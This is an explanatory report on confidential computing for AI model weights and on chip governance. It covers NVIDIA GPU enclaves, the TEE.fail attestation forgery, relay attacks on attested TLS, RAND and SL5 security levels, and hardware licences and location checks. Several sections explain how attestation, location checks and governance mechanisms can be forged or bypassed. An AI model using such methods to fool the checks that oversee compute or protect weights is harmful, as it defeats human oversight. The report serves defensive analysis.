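The customer first starts a confidential virtual machine using TDX or SEV-SNP, and the hypervisor assigns a GPU to it. In confidential mode, the GPU blocks the host from a protected region of GPU memory. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) adds that the GPU locks out the server's management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff administer the machine remotely. The GPU also switches off its debugging port and its performance counters, because the counters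 could serve as a side channel.

Each GPU has its own identity key, which NVIDIA certifies. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov et al., 2026) describes how a customer uses this key. Whenever the GPU starts, it creates an attestation key and signs that key with the identity key. The GPU's signed report works much like a processor's, but the verifier compares its measurements with values that NVIDIA publishes for each driver and firmware version. The verifier also checks that NVIDIA has not revoked the certificates.

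The customer now has two reports to check, one from the processor and one from the GPU. Intel calls the two enclaves independent and notes that customers needed a different service to verify each one. Intel and NVIDIA have since combined these services for TDX and the H100.

Data also has to move between the two enclaves. By default, the processor stops devices from reading a confidential virtual machine's memory, so the GPU's driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, agrees on an encryption key with the GPU. The driver puts encrypted data in a shared area called a bounce buffer, and the GPU copies the data from there and decrypts it in its protected memory. The GPU returns results the same way.

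This link has the protections that server memory lacks. A counter changes how each message is encrypted, so sending the same data twice produces different ciphertext. Each end keeps its own count, so a replayed message fails, and a check value exposes any alteration. Because messages on a link arrive in order, it needs only one counter at each end, while memory would need one for every block.

### What changed with Blackwell

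Large models run on several GPUs at once, connected by NVIDIA's NVLink. On Hopper, a customer could assign all eight GPUs in a server to one confidential virtual machine, but the traffic between them was unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts this traffic. Blackwell GPUs can also exchange data with a compatible processor without a bounce buffer, although Nertney and Mandakolathur described this in August 2025 as an option for future systems.

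| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B100, B200) |
|---|---|---|
| Host requirement | Confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor | The same |
| Link between processor and GPU | Encrypted, through a bounce buffer | Encrypted, through a bounce buffer or directly |
| Links between GPUs | Unencrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Unencrypted, with outside access blocked | Outside access blocked; NVIDIA does not clearly state that it is encrypted |

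Sources disagree about whether the H100 encrypts its GPU memory. Asad, McClurg and Andrade (2026) write in *C8s* that NVIDIA's confidential mode encrypts GPU memory on the H100 and later chips, but *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) describes the H100's memory as unprotected and the B100's as encrypted.

According to NVIDIA, the Hopper-generation H100 keeps data unencrypted in its memory, so *C8s* is wrong about this chip. NVIDIA considers the data safe from common physical tools such as interposers because the memory is in the same package as the GPU. Reaching the wires inside that package would be much harder than attaching an interposer to a removable memory module.

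Blackwell's protection depends on the product. NVIDIA's release notes for the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell state that the GPU encrypts its traffic with external memory. The company's white paper does not say this about the B200, a data center chip with memory inside the package. It does mention keys used to encrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", but that passage also covers Hopper, so it does not establish that the B200 encrypts its memory.

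The outside evidence is no stronger. When *Confidential LLM Inference* appeared, no cloud provider offered the B100 in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, also describe the B200's memory as encrypted, but they tested only the chip's speed and assumed it was secure. A company protecting valuable weights should assume that anyone who gets inside the package can read the B200's memory. This exposes the weights much less than an unencrypted memory module would, but a state with a good laboratory might still be able to read them.

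### A genuine report from the wrong computer

In their August 2025 white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed protection against "basic physical attacks" among NVIDIA's goals. These attacks included the use of interposers on a server's DDR memory. NVIDIA's goal therefore depended on a protection that Intel and AMD did not promise.

TEE.fail showed the consequence about ten weeks later. Chuang and colleagues copied Intel's attestation keys from a host processor, then examined dstack, Phala Network's tool for running applications in TDX. They forged the processor's report and presented an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. Two applications, a host for programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's checks while running without any enclave protection.

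The researchers used a borrowed report that correctly described a real GPU in confidential mode, while the customer's data went somewhere else. They did not have to break the GPU or copy any of NVIDIA's keys. Software in the confidential virtual machine would normally detect the mismatch, because it checks the GPU and sets up the encrypted link itself. But the customer relies on the processor's report to know that this software is running. If an attacker can forge that report, the customer can't be sure that the GPU was checked.

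A set of reports is therefore only as trustworthy as its least secure signer. A key broker that accepts 10,000 servers relies on 10,000 processors to keep their keys secret, and an attacker who steals one key can forge a report that the broker will accept. A genuine report from an NVIDIA chip does not make up for a forged report from an Intel processor.

The reports also have to refer to the same machine. If the GPU's report identified the virtual machine using it, an attacker could not use a report from a GPU elsewhere. But an attacker with a forged processor report and a genuine GPU in the same server would still control the driver, which handles the data before encrypting it for the GPU. As long as the weights pass through the host in readable form, the host's processor has to be trustworthy.

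*SoK: Analysis of Accelerator TEE Designs* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 enclave designs for GPUs and other specialized chips and found that 42 also relied on a processor's enclave. Most lacked features needed for correct attestation.

NVIDIA's next system, Vera Rubin, may change who signs the attestations. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single protected domain covering a whole rack, with 72 GPUs and 36 NVIDIA CPUs. A stolen Intel key should be useless against such a rack, but the customer would then depend on NVIDIA for both the CPUs and the GPUs.

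### When the connection ends outside the enclave

Two genuine reports from the right server show the customer that a sound enclave exists, but the customer also has to know that their connection ends inside it. Many services try to guarantee this with attested TLS, which adds an attestation report to TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic. In the designs at issue, the server presents its report during the opening handshake, in which the two sides agree on encryption keys.

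An attacker can exploit this by placing a machine between the customer and the enclave. When the customer asks for proof, that machine passes the request to the real enclave and returns the enclave's report. The report is valid, so the customer sends private data, encrypted with keys the attacker holds. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, point out that the attacker can forward each request to the real service, so the answers look normal.

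Protocol designers try to prevent this by putting a value specific to the connection into a free field of the report. Muhammad Usama Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, led a team that tested seven ways of doing so with ProVerif, a program that searches mathematical models of protocols for attacks. None of the seven prevented relaying, according to *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026).

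Four of the methods used a single value: a random number from the customer's TLS software, a separate random number for attestation, a value derived during the handshake, or the server's public key. The other three combined these. The team checked whether each method tied the report to

1. the secret that the two sides first agree on,
2. the keys that encrypt the rest of the handshake, and
3. the keys that encrypt the customer's data.

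The three methods that included the value derived during the handshake passed the first test but failed the other two. The remaining four methods failed all three. A customer needs a method that passes the third test, because only the keys it checks determine who can read the data. The team's own improved method passed the first two tests, but they doubt that any method confined to the handshake can pass the third without further assumptions. They recommend sending the report after the handshake, once the final keys exist.

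SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) lists Meta's Private Processing and Edgeless Systems' Contrast as affected. Private Processing applies AI to WhatsApp users' messages and is designed to keep Meta from reading them. Meta's method uses only the random number from the customer's TLS software, and an attacker can pass that number on to the real server. A 2025 outside security review of Private Processing missed the problem.

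Sardar and colleagues first reported the flaw to a vendor in October 2025. Cocos AI, whose software was also affected, published an advisory in March 2026, and Edgeless Systems followed in July. The team does not list Meta among the vendors that acknowledged the flaw. The evidence about Meta concerns its published design, and the team does not report intercepting anyone's WhatsApp data.

The attack is harder when the report includes the server's public key, because the attacker then also needs the matching private key. Sakurai considers such methods robust and argues that, under TEE Anchor's assumptions, the key could leak only through a physical attack. This seems too optimistic as a general rule, because SKYFALL took a disk-encryption key from a confidential virtual machine using software alone. Sardar and colleagues stress that their attack does not require physical access.

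The flaw received a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, compared with 5.9 for Fabricked. Sardar and colleagues take this as a sign that attested TLS is one of the weakest parts of confidential computing. The comparison is of limited use because TEE.fail has no score. Still, a relay attacker doesn't need an interposer or control of the enclave's processor, only a position on the path between customer and enclave. The operator of a private AI service usually has that position.

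Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* accepts the finding but objects to headlines that called the trust mechanism of confidential computing broken. It argues that the researchers broke one way of building the protocol and left the hardware and attestation itself intact. That is correct, and it makes this flaw easier to repair than TEE.fail, because a software update can change the protocol. Gu and colleagues offer one possible repair that requires no changes to applications. It verifies that the server created its temporary key for the connection inside the enclave, and holds back outgoing traffic until the check succeeds.

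Relaying threatens users' prompts more than model weights. In the NIST example, an attacker who relayed the exchange would receive a model key that only the attested virtual machine can decrypt. Often only the connection's encryption protects a user's prompt, and the attacker's machine can remove it.

### What the protection costs in speed

Asad and Grunseid, who work for the confidential computing company Confidential.ai, measured the performance overhead of the confidential features on a server with eight B200 GPUs and an Intel processor. They ran the same models with the features on and off.

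| Workload on B200 GPUs | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Running a model on one GPU, with adapted software | Under 1% |
| Running a 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Running the same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Running models with standard, unadapted software | 30 to 40% |
| Training a model on eight GPUs | 10 to 13% |

The GPU's calculations take no longer in confidential mode. The delay comes from communication, and part of it is a fixed delay for each task the processor sends to the GPU. Sending a task normally took about 3.5 microseconds, and encryption raised this to 15.7. In a simulation of a language model, each step involved 181 tasks. Sent separately, they took 2.6 milliseconds per step without protection and 6.4 with it. The extra 12 microseconds or so per task account for more than half of the increase. When the software bundled all 181 tasks into one submission,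 each step took 2.50 milliseconds without protection and 2.59 with it, a slowdown of 4 percent.

Bundling tasks does not help with traffic between GPUs, because every byte still has to be encrypted. Training involves a lot of this traffic, which accounts for its higher overhead. Loading a model is also slower. The encrypted link from the processor carried about 10 gigabytes per second, so loading 100 gigabytes of weights would take about ten seconds, but this happens only when the model starts.

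Older tests found much larger losses. Schambach and colleagues ran a language model with 8 billion parameters on an H200, the last Hopper chip. Protection reduced throughput by 63 percent with one request at a time and by 35 percent with 64 at a time. The move to Blackwell does not explain the whole improvement, because standard software on Blackwell also lost 30 to 40 percent. Much of the difference probably comes from the software and the size of the workload.

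Asad and Grunseid's company benefits from reporting a small slowdown, and they tested only one server. But their comparison is careful, they publish the bad results too, and they cite a similar finding by NVIDIA. If an AI company adapts its software, the slowdown is therefore a weak reason to leave its weights unprotected while serving a model. The decision is harder for training, because a tenth of a large training run can cost a great deal of money.

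According to NVIDIA, attestation typically happens once, at startup, so checking the reports adds no overhead to individual requests. But a check at startup cannot detect an attack that begins later, as Battering RAM did. Sardar and colleagues argue that services generally need to repeat attestation while they run.

### What private AI services add to the enclave

Companies that offer private AI services add other safeguards to the enclave, and a common one helps outsiders check whether the attested software does what the company says it does. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, for example, runs on Apple's own chips, and Apple publishes every production version of the service's software in a public log. Users' devices connect only to servers whose attested measurements are in the log. Apple could still publish software that doesn't do what it claims, but outsiders would have a record of it.

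Other additions guard against the service's own staff. Most large services run on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many servers. Schambach and colleagues warn that a Kubernetes administrator can enter a confidential virtual machine with an ordinary command and act as its most privileged user, without exploiting any hardware flaw. Their system, EnclaveX, measures the AI application separately and gives the decryption keys only to it, so an administrator who enters the virtual machine does not find them. It also disables the functions that would let the administrator copy the application's memory. In their tests, these measures caused no noticeable slowdown beyond that of the enclaves themselves.

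Confidential.ai's C8s also treats the people who run the cluster as untrusted. Each server runs only programs on a signed list, even if the cluster's management software instructs it to run others. The weights stay encrypted in storage, and a separate attested service releases their key only to programs that pass its checks. Users can also encrypt their requests directly for a group of approved enclaves, which hides the contents from anyone who relays them as well as from a dishonest administrator.

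None of these measures protects against an attacker with an interposer, and the threat model of C8s explicitly excludes such attacks. Schambach and colleagues include physical attacks such as memory probing in the threat model for EnclaveX, but it runs on TDX, which TEE.fail broke. Separating the application from the administrator does not help if the attacker can forge the report that releases the application's keys.

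C8s also excludes from its scope an attack that needs no access to the server. A customer can send a model a very large number of questions and train another model on the answers. The enclave would be working correctly throughout, because the service is meant to answer questions.

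## Weight security: what RAND's levels and the SL5 standard ask of hardware

Whether an enclave protects model weights well enough depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) describes five levels of defense, which later proposals use to judge whether protection is adequate. Its researchers interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to extortion and military takeover.

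### RAND's five levels

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | What it asks of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary modern devices |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Guarded data centers and a system for managing keys |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Machines not shared with other organizations |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing "when available", and hardware limits on outgoing data |
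| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | An isolated network, or sealed devices that hold the weights |

Confidential computing comes in at SL4. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the strategic next step for protecting weights, although RAND considered it unready for production in mid-2024. RAND also attached three conditions:

1. The enclave resists physical attacks.
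2. The key that encrypts the weights originates inside the enclave and never leaves it.
3. The enclave runs only audited, signed code, which outputs the model's answers and nothing else.

An AI company can meet the second and third conditions through careful engineering, but the first depends on the chip makers. RAND noted that GPU enclaves did not meet it, and the interposer attacks have since shown that Intel's and AMD's enclaves do not meet it either. A server that combines current Intel or AMD processors with NVIDIA's GPUs therefore falls short of what RAND wanted even for SL4.

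For SL5, RAND proposed a device modeled on the hardware security modules that guard cryptographic keys. It would hold the weights in a tamperproof enclosure, and its hardware would allow only fine-tuning and answering requests. RAND knew of no such device and concluded that nobody could achieve SL5 at the time.

### The SL5 standard

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) began turning RAND's top level, SL5, into a specification in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025. Their first draft, from March 2026, covers measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing buildings and designing chips. They want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

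The adversary in the draft is comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge. This adversary can work for years, spend up to $1 billion and use access that a state has built over decades.

The draft standard is mainly intended for a company whose AI is close to doing AI research on its own. Much of the model's value then comes from internal use, so the company can run it on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the weights are kept in smaller isolated networks called "Weight Enclaves", which are guarded groups of computers, not hardware enclaves. Each occupies a single site and runs only tested and signed code. Outgoing bandwidth is physically limited, so larger transfers have to be made on encrypted disks. This might make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

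Thiergart and colleagues want each AI chip to protect the weights even if an attacker controls the host computer. Data should arrive encrypted from its source, and only the AI chip should decrypt it. TEE.fail shows why they ask for this, since the researchers passed NVIDIA's checks by forging a report from the host's Intel processor.

| Demand on the AI chip | Current products |
|---|---|
| The chip itself blocks the host from its memory | NVIDIA's Blackwell relies on an enclave in the host's processor |
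| The chip runs only signed code | Blackwell relies on the host's enclave for this too |
| Approved operations cannot leak the weights in combination | Current products have no mechanism to ensure this |
| Links between chips are encrypted | Blackwell encrypts links among up to eight GPUs |
| The chip resists tampering wherever it holds unencrypted data | Vendors' threat models exclude physical attacks |

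The third demand goes beyond checking signatures, because ordinary operations could together carry weights out of the chip. For example, one operation could copy the weights to a buffer and another could send out the buffer's contents. To prevent this, the chip could enforce an approved order of operations, or the AI company could combine operations into larger blocks and verify that the blocks do not leak weights. The second option takes more engineering but does not need the chip maker's help.

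Closing most of the other gaps requires new chips, and AI companies have to request the necessary features before the chip maker finishes the design. The draft leaves open whether suitable chips will be available in time. NVIDIA has made progress on encrypted links. According to VentureBeat, its Vera Rubin system encrypts every connection within a rack. That would protect data traveling between chips, but not data inside a chip that someone has opened.

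The building requirements follow US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms that hold secret information. Two authorized people must be present at all times, and they escort everyone else, including the vendors' technicians. Filters on the power lines keep outsiders from using electricity consumption to infer what the computers are doing. The racks that process weights need radio shielding of 100 decibels, which lets through one ten-billionth of a signal's power.

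### Anthropic's design for confidential inference

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, describes how a company could run a model on someone else's computers without revealing the weights to the computers' owner. As in the NIST example, the enclave obtains the model's decryption key through attestation. The program inside the enclave contains no secrets of its own, so the cloud provider and the customers can inspect its source code, compile it themselves, and check that the result matches the program in the enclave.

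The hardest choice in the design is where to keep the key. A cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient option, but anyone who takes over the AI company's administrator account could edit the access policy and decrypt the weights. An AI company that builds its own service avoids this danger, but it has to secure the service and its connection to the enclave, and check attestation reports correctly. The third option is to run the key service inside an enclave, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic believe RAND's second condition effectively requires. This removes the administrator's power over the key but makes the enclave's hardware the key's main protection.

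Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that their design inherits weaknesses, including side channels, physical attacks, forged attestation reports, flaws in the GPU's protections, and hardware altered before delivery. An attacker could also run an old enclave program with a known flaw if the AI company forgot to revoke that program's access to the key. The paper recommends prompt patching and, for SL5, a team that searches for undiscovered flaws.

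The paper assumes too much when it requires the cloud provider to guarantee that nobody has compromised the hardware root of trust. Amazon may be able to promise this for its Nitro enclaves because it designs that system. A provider that rents out Intel or AMD servers cannot, because TEE.fail and BadFuse showed that someone can extract signing secrets from a chip the provider has never owned.

The paper describes a design, so it does not show that Anthropic protects its own weights this way. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the 2026 SL5 draft, but according to its acknowledgments, contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it. NVIDIA offers Confidential Bare Metal to companies that build frontier models, for use across many providers' data centers. This suggests that NVIDIA expects demand from these companies, but it does not show that any of them keeps its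 weights in enclaves.

### Why limits on outgoing data do not protect keys

Weights have one property that helps the defender, which is their size. For SL4, RAND suggests hardware that limits outgoing network traffic to, for instance, 5 percent of the weights' size per year. For a one-terabyte model, this allows about 1,600 bytes per second. Suppose an attacker who has broken in can send out 1,000 bytes per second without exceeding the limit:

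weights: 1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 1,000 bytes per second = 1 billion seconds, or about 32 years

key: 32 bytes ÷ 1,000 bytes per second = 0.032 seconds

A thief may not need the whole terabyte. If the model stores each weight in 16 bits, a copy with 4 bits per weight takes up a quarter of the space and can still perform well. Many models also consist of specialized parts, and RAND warns that a quarter of such a model might be dangerous. Together, these reductions leave 62.5 gigabytes, which would take two years to send. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the weights are at most a tenth of their actual size. A company that runs the model at 100 sites also has to add up the traffic from all of them, because 100 such leaks could carry the full terabyte in under four months.

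No workable limit on outgoing data would protect the key. To keep a 32-byte key from leaving within a year, the company would have to allow out less than one byte every 11 days, and even a one-sentence answer from the model is longer than the key. RAND's stricter suggested limit for staff who run their own code on the weights is 400 kilobytes per hour, which would let the key out in about 0.3 seconds. Monitoring is also unlikely to detect so little data.

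But a key is useless without the encrypted weights, which are as large as the originals. If every encrypted copy is behind the same limit, a thief who has the key still needs 32 years to get the weights out. If a copy is in ordinary cloud storage, a thief who gets in could download it in less than three hours at 100 megabytes per second.

This makes it risky to follow Pattern Labs and Anthropic's advice that a company can store encrypted weights with less protection than the enclave. Their own threat model assumes that the attacker may control that storage. The encryption holds only while the key stays secret, and Foreshadow, PLATYPUS and SKYFALL all extracted keys from enclaves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that thieves may take encrypted weights now and wait for a way to decrypt them. A company that expects further breaks should guard encrypted copies almost as carefully as the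 originals, including backups and the disks that would be sent between sites under the SL5 draft. Using a different key for each copy would also limit what a thief gains from any one key.

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about limiting outgoing data. Some considered it an extremely useful defense that would hardly affect legitimate use, while others thought it would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate use. Whether a limit is practical depends largely on how the company uses the model. At six bytes per word, 1,600 bytes per second is about 270 words per second, shared by everyone using that copy of the model. This is far too little for a busy public chatbot but could be enough for an internal research system that sends out only its conclusions. Thiergart and colleagues focus on the second case and suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the protected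 network. They have not yet set a specific limit.

The limit also does little to protect a company's research ideas. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation can be enough to pass some of them on. A thief who learns how to train a comparable model may not need the weights, although training it would still require a lot of computing power.

### A useful layer or false confidence

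Enclaves are most useful against an intruder who takes over the server's software, because that intruder also needs an unpatched hardware flaw. Enclaves also encourage companies to give the weights only to a small, audited program. They reduce speed only slightly if the company adapts its software.

The opposing worry is that companies will trust enclaves too much. RAND's online guide, for example, calls them "tamper-proof." A forged attestation report is worse than no report, because it gives a careful customer apparent proof that the weights are safe. Sales pitches for enclaves can also increase the danger by encouraging companies to put weights in buildings they would not otherwise trust. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, the blogger elsiejang1 argues that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip and data center holding them.

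RAND's rule about independent layers helps to settle this disagreement. RAND calls for two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and each must hold even if all the others fail. An enclave can reasonably count as one layer against a remote intruder, but not against someone who can open the server and control its software, because the published interposer attacks defeat it and leave only the guards to keep that person out. An enclave therefore improves security if the company keeps its other defenses as strong as before, but it may reduce security if the company uses it to justify cheaper storage or a less trusted building.

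### What a guarded data center would stop

| Attack | Would guards stop it? | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow, Downfall, SKYFALL | No | The attacker needs only software access |
| PLATYPUS, Plundervolt | No | Software can use the power meter or voltage control |
| BadFuse, Fabricked, Mior | No | An administrator can control the firmware and hypervisor remotely |
| The 2021 glitch on AMD's security processor | On servers inside | The attacker can extract a root secret from a chip bought elsewhere |
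| BadRAM | Mostly, on servers inside | Some memory modules let software change their size record |
| Battering RAM, WireTap, TEE.fail, DDRop | On servers inside | Someone may tamper with hardware before delivery, or use a server elsewhere to deceive the key broker |
| Relaying an attested connection | No | The attacker needs only a position on the network |

Guards therefore help most against the attacks that vendors leave out of their threat models. The company also needs a list of approved chips to block reports forged with secrets from servers elsewhere, and strict control over software to address the attacks that guards do not stop. For example, an outsider cannot easily attempt Foreshadow on a machine that no other organization uses and that runs only signed code, because they must first get their own code onto it.

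Ordinary guards may not be enough against DDRop, since an accomplice needs only one visit of a few minutes to the server. The SL5 draft's rules on escorts and two-person access would make that visit much harder. The draft also calls for physically inspecting critical parts before first use, for example by X-ray, which might catch an interposer installed during shipping. RAND adds frequent inspections, such as weekly checks for drill holes and replaced cables.

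These rules work only if the people enforcing them are loyal to the owner of the weights. In a rented data center, the guards usually answer to the cloud provider. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet even its SL4 rules for storing weights. A company aiming for SL4 or SL5 may therefore need its own building, or close control over someone else's. The enclave would then mainly protect the weights from remote intruders and the company's own administrators.

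Nevo, the lead author of RAND's study, wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could make full use of frontier AI while defending it against the most capable states. Nevo expects full-scale facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars and to need government support, and proposes starting with small pilot sites that run models but do not train them. In an emergency, these sites could also house a model that turns out to be dangerous only after training.

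## On-chip governance: when the chip's owner is the attacker

A company that protects its own weights can choose the guards, but a government that wants to know how a foreign company uses AI chips has no staff on site. On-chip governance mechanisms still have to work against an owner who can open the server, replace its software and practice attacks on spare chips. The physical attacks that Intel and AMD exclude from their threat models are therefore an ordinary risk for these mechanisms.

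### What each proposal needs from the chip

The simplest proposals are usage reports and operating licences, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put forward in 2024. For a usage report, the chip counts its calculations, signs the total and sends it to a regulator. For a licence, the regulator signs a permission for a set period or amount of computing, and the chip slows down or stops when the permission runs out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a RAND version in which a chip without a valid licence drops to 1 percent of its normal speed, so a month's work would take more than eight years. Intel already sells a similar commercial service that unlocks extra processor features.

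NVIDIA's H100 has counters for calculations, memory use and traffic between chips. Ansari considers them the cheapest basis for usage reports but also the weakest, because firmware can access them and NVIDIA designed them for debugging. The counters also conflict with confidentiality, so NVIDIA's confidential mode switches them off. To offer both usage reports and confidentiality, a chip would need counters that only a protected part of the chip could read, and reports too coarse to reveal what the customer was doing.

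In 2025 Petrie and colleagues proposed *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or FlexHEG. A second processor, in a sealed enclosure, would monitor every instruction and all data entering or leaving the AI chip. It could count the chip's computations, record fingerprints of the training data, and help an owner prove, for example, that the chip had not trained a model above a certain size. If sensors detected an intrusion, the second processor would erase its secrets and could permanently disable the AI chip.

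Nobody has published how much this monitoring would slow the chip. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they say early ones "may need to compromise on security" and that strong physical protection could take several years.

Petrie's other 2025 proposal spreads thousands of small off-switches through the chip instead of using an enclosure. Each switch controls a piece of circuitry that the chip needs and has an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. When the allowance reaches zero, the switch shuts off its piece unless it has received a new licence. A switch needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 switches would need 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100.

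Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for defenses against power analysis and voltage glitches. But switches four times as large would still take up only 2 percent of the chip, so space is probably not the main obstacle. The extra design work and power use, which Ansari also mentions, may be harder to accept. Many switches help if an attacker has to defeat each one separately, but a flaw in their shared design would affect them all.

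| Proposal | What has to stay secret | What the chip has to do correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Usage reports | The chip's signing key | Count all of its computing |
| Operating licences | The regulator's signing key, kept outside the chip | Reject expired and invalid licences |
| Flexible guarantees | The keys inside the enclosure | Monitor all traffic and detect intrusion |
| Spread-out off-switches | The regulator's signing key, kept outside the chip | Shut off when the allowance runs out |
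| Location checks | The chip's signing key | Answer quickly |

The enclave breaks threaten some of these mechanisms more than others. Foreshadow and TEE.fail extracted signing keys, which an owner could use to forge usage reports or locations. These attacks would be less useful against Petrie's off-switches, which contain only the regulator's public key, and that key is not secret. To defeat an off-switch, the owner has to make the chip malfunction, as the 2021 glitch attack did when it caused AMD's security processor to accept the wrong key.

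### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Location checks are the closest to actual use because the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China and smugglers have evaded the rules on a large scale. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

In the most discussed method, a server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometers away. If the signal went through optical fiber, where light travels more slowly, the limit is about 1,000 kilometers. The owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several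 dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

This reasoning assumes that the signing key exists only in the chip. If the owner has copied the key, another computer can answer from an approved country while the chip works somewhere else. Even a correct location doesn't show who is using the chip, since a company in China can rent computing time in a foreign data center.

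The US Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 but not yet law, would direct the Commerce Department to require checks on advanced AI chips sent abroad. Congressional leaders plan to attach it and two other chip export bills to the annual defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on December 3, 2026. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a Politico report that this was the first time Scott had signaled support for the bills.

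Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act's prospects look good. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, was more cautious. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), he put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures pass at up to 65 percent.

The Act may not change the chips at all. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism", which can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits at the customer's site. The department would choose among these, but could require only techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law.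 That wording excludes sealed enclosures and off-switches for now, because nobody has built them.

Rehman objects to the word "periodic" because an owner who can predict an inspection can move smuggled chips out beforehand. Rehman argues for random or very short-notice visits, like those used in nuclear inspections. The objection does not depend on legal expertise, which Rehman disclaims. The quoted text does not prevent surprise visits, so the department could fix the problem in its own rules.

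The industry has disagreed about whether tracking is possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, said NVIDIA's staff had told him they could track the chips. The staff put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

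NVIDIA's later actions support Foster's account. On November 30 the company said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) based outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) says the tool verifies the identity and location of NVIDIA's products for Commerce Department audits. NVIDIA can therefore track chips whose operators cooperate. This doesn't show whether the tool could withstand an operator who had copied a chip's key, and a smuggler could choose not to install it.

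### What game consoles show about hostile owners

No AI chip with these functions has yet faced years of attack by its owners, but game consoles have. Console makers want their machines to run only approved software, partly to prevent piracy. Millions of people have had a console at home and a motive to get around the restriction.

Microsoft's Xbox 360 went on sale in 2005. In 2011 hobbyists published the reset glitch, a form of fault injection that made the console accept unapproved software at startup. Each owner had to modify their own console, but sellers soon offered ready-made kits.

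Microsoft designed the next console, the Xbox One, to resist physical attacks by its owner. Pure Xbox (2026) recalls a 2019 talk in which Microsoft security engineer Tony Chen explained how the team had secured it and how this differed from earlier models. The console went on sale in November 2013, and its security held for more than 12 years, until security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented a successful attack at RE//verse, a reverse-engineering conference, in early 2026. Windows Report's *Xbox One Security Streak Broken After Console Reportedly Hacked* quotes Gaasedelen as saying in his talk that in 2013 "some kind of iron curtain came down" on Xbox security.

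A voltage glitch eventually broke the Xbox One, in what TechSpot calls the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defenses. Like the 2021 attack on AMD's security processor, it targeted read-only startup code, so Microsoft cannot patch the flaw. The damage seems limited, however. According to TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked*, the attack is complex, works only on the original model and is impractical for widespread use.

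The Xbox One is the best evidence that a company can build affordable hardware that resists its owner. It held out for twelve years, which is probably longer than most AI chips stay worth using. It also came after a failure, which suggests that the first generation of governance hardware may do worse than the second.

In some ways, the comparison with consoles makes AI chips look more secure than they are. Breaking a console saves its owner the price of some games, while an AI chip can cost tens of thousands of dollars and a large data center has thousands of them. Hobbyists also often publish their results, but a state that broke a governance mechanism would keep quiet, so a record of public breaks would be less informative about AI chips than about consoles. Microsoft also controlled the whole console, whereas an AI server usually combines a processor from one company with AI chips from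 another, and TEE.fail exploited the connection between the two.

### A break for each chip or a key for many

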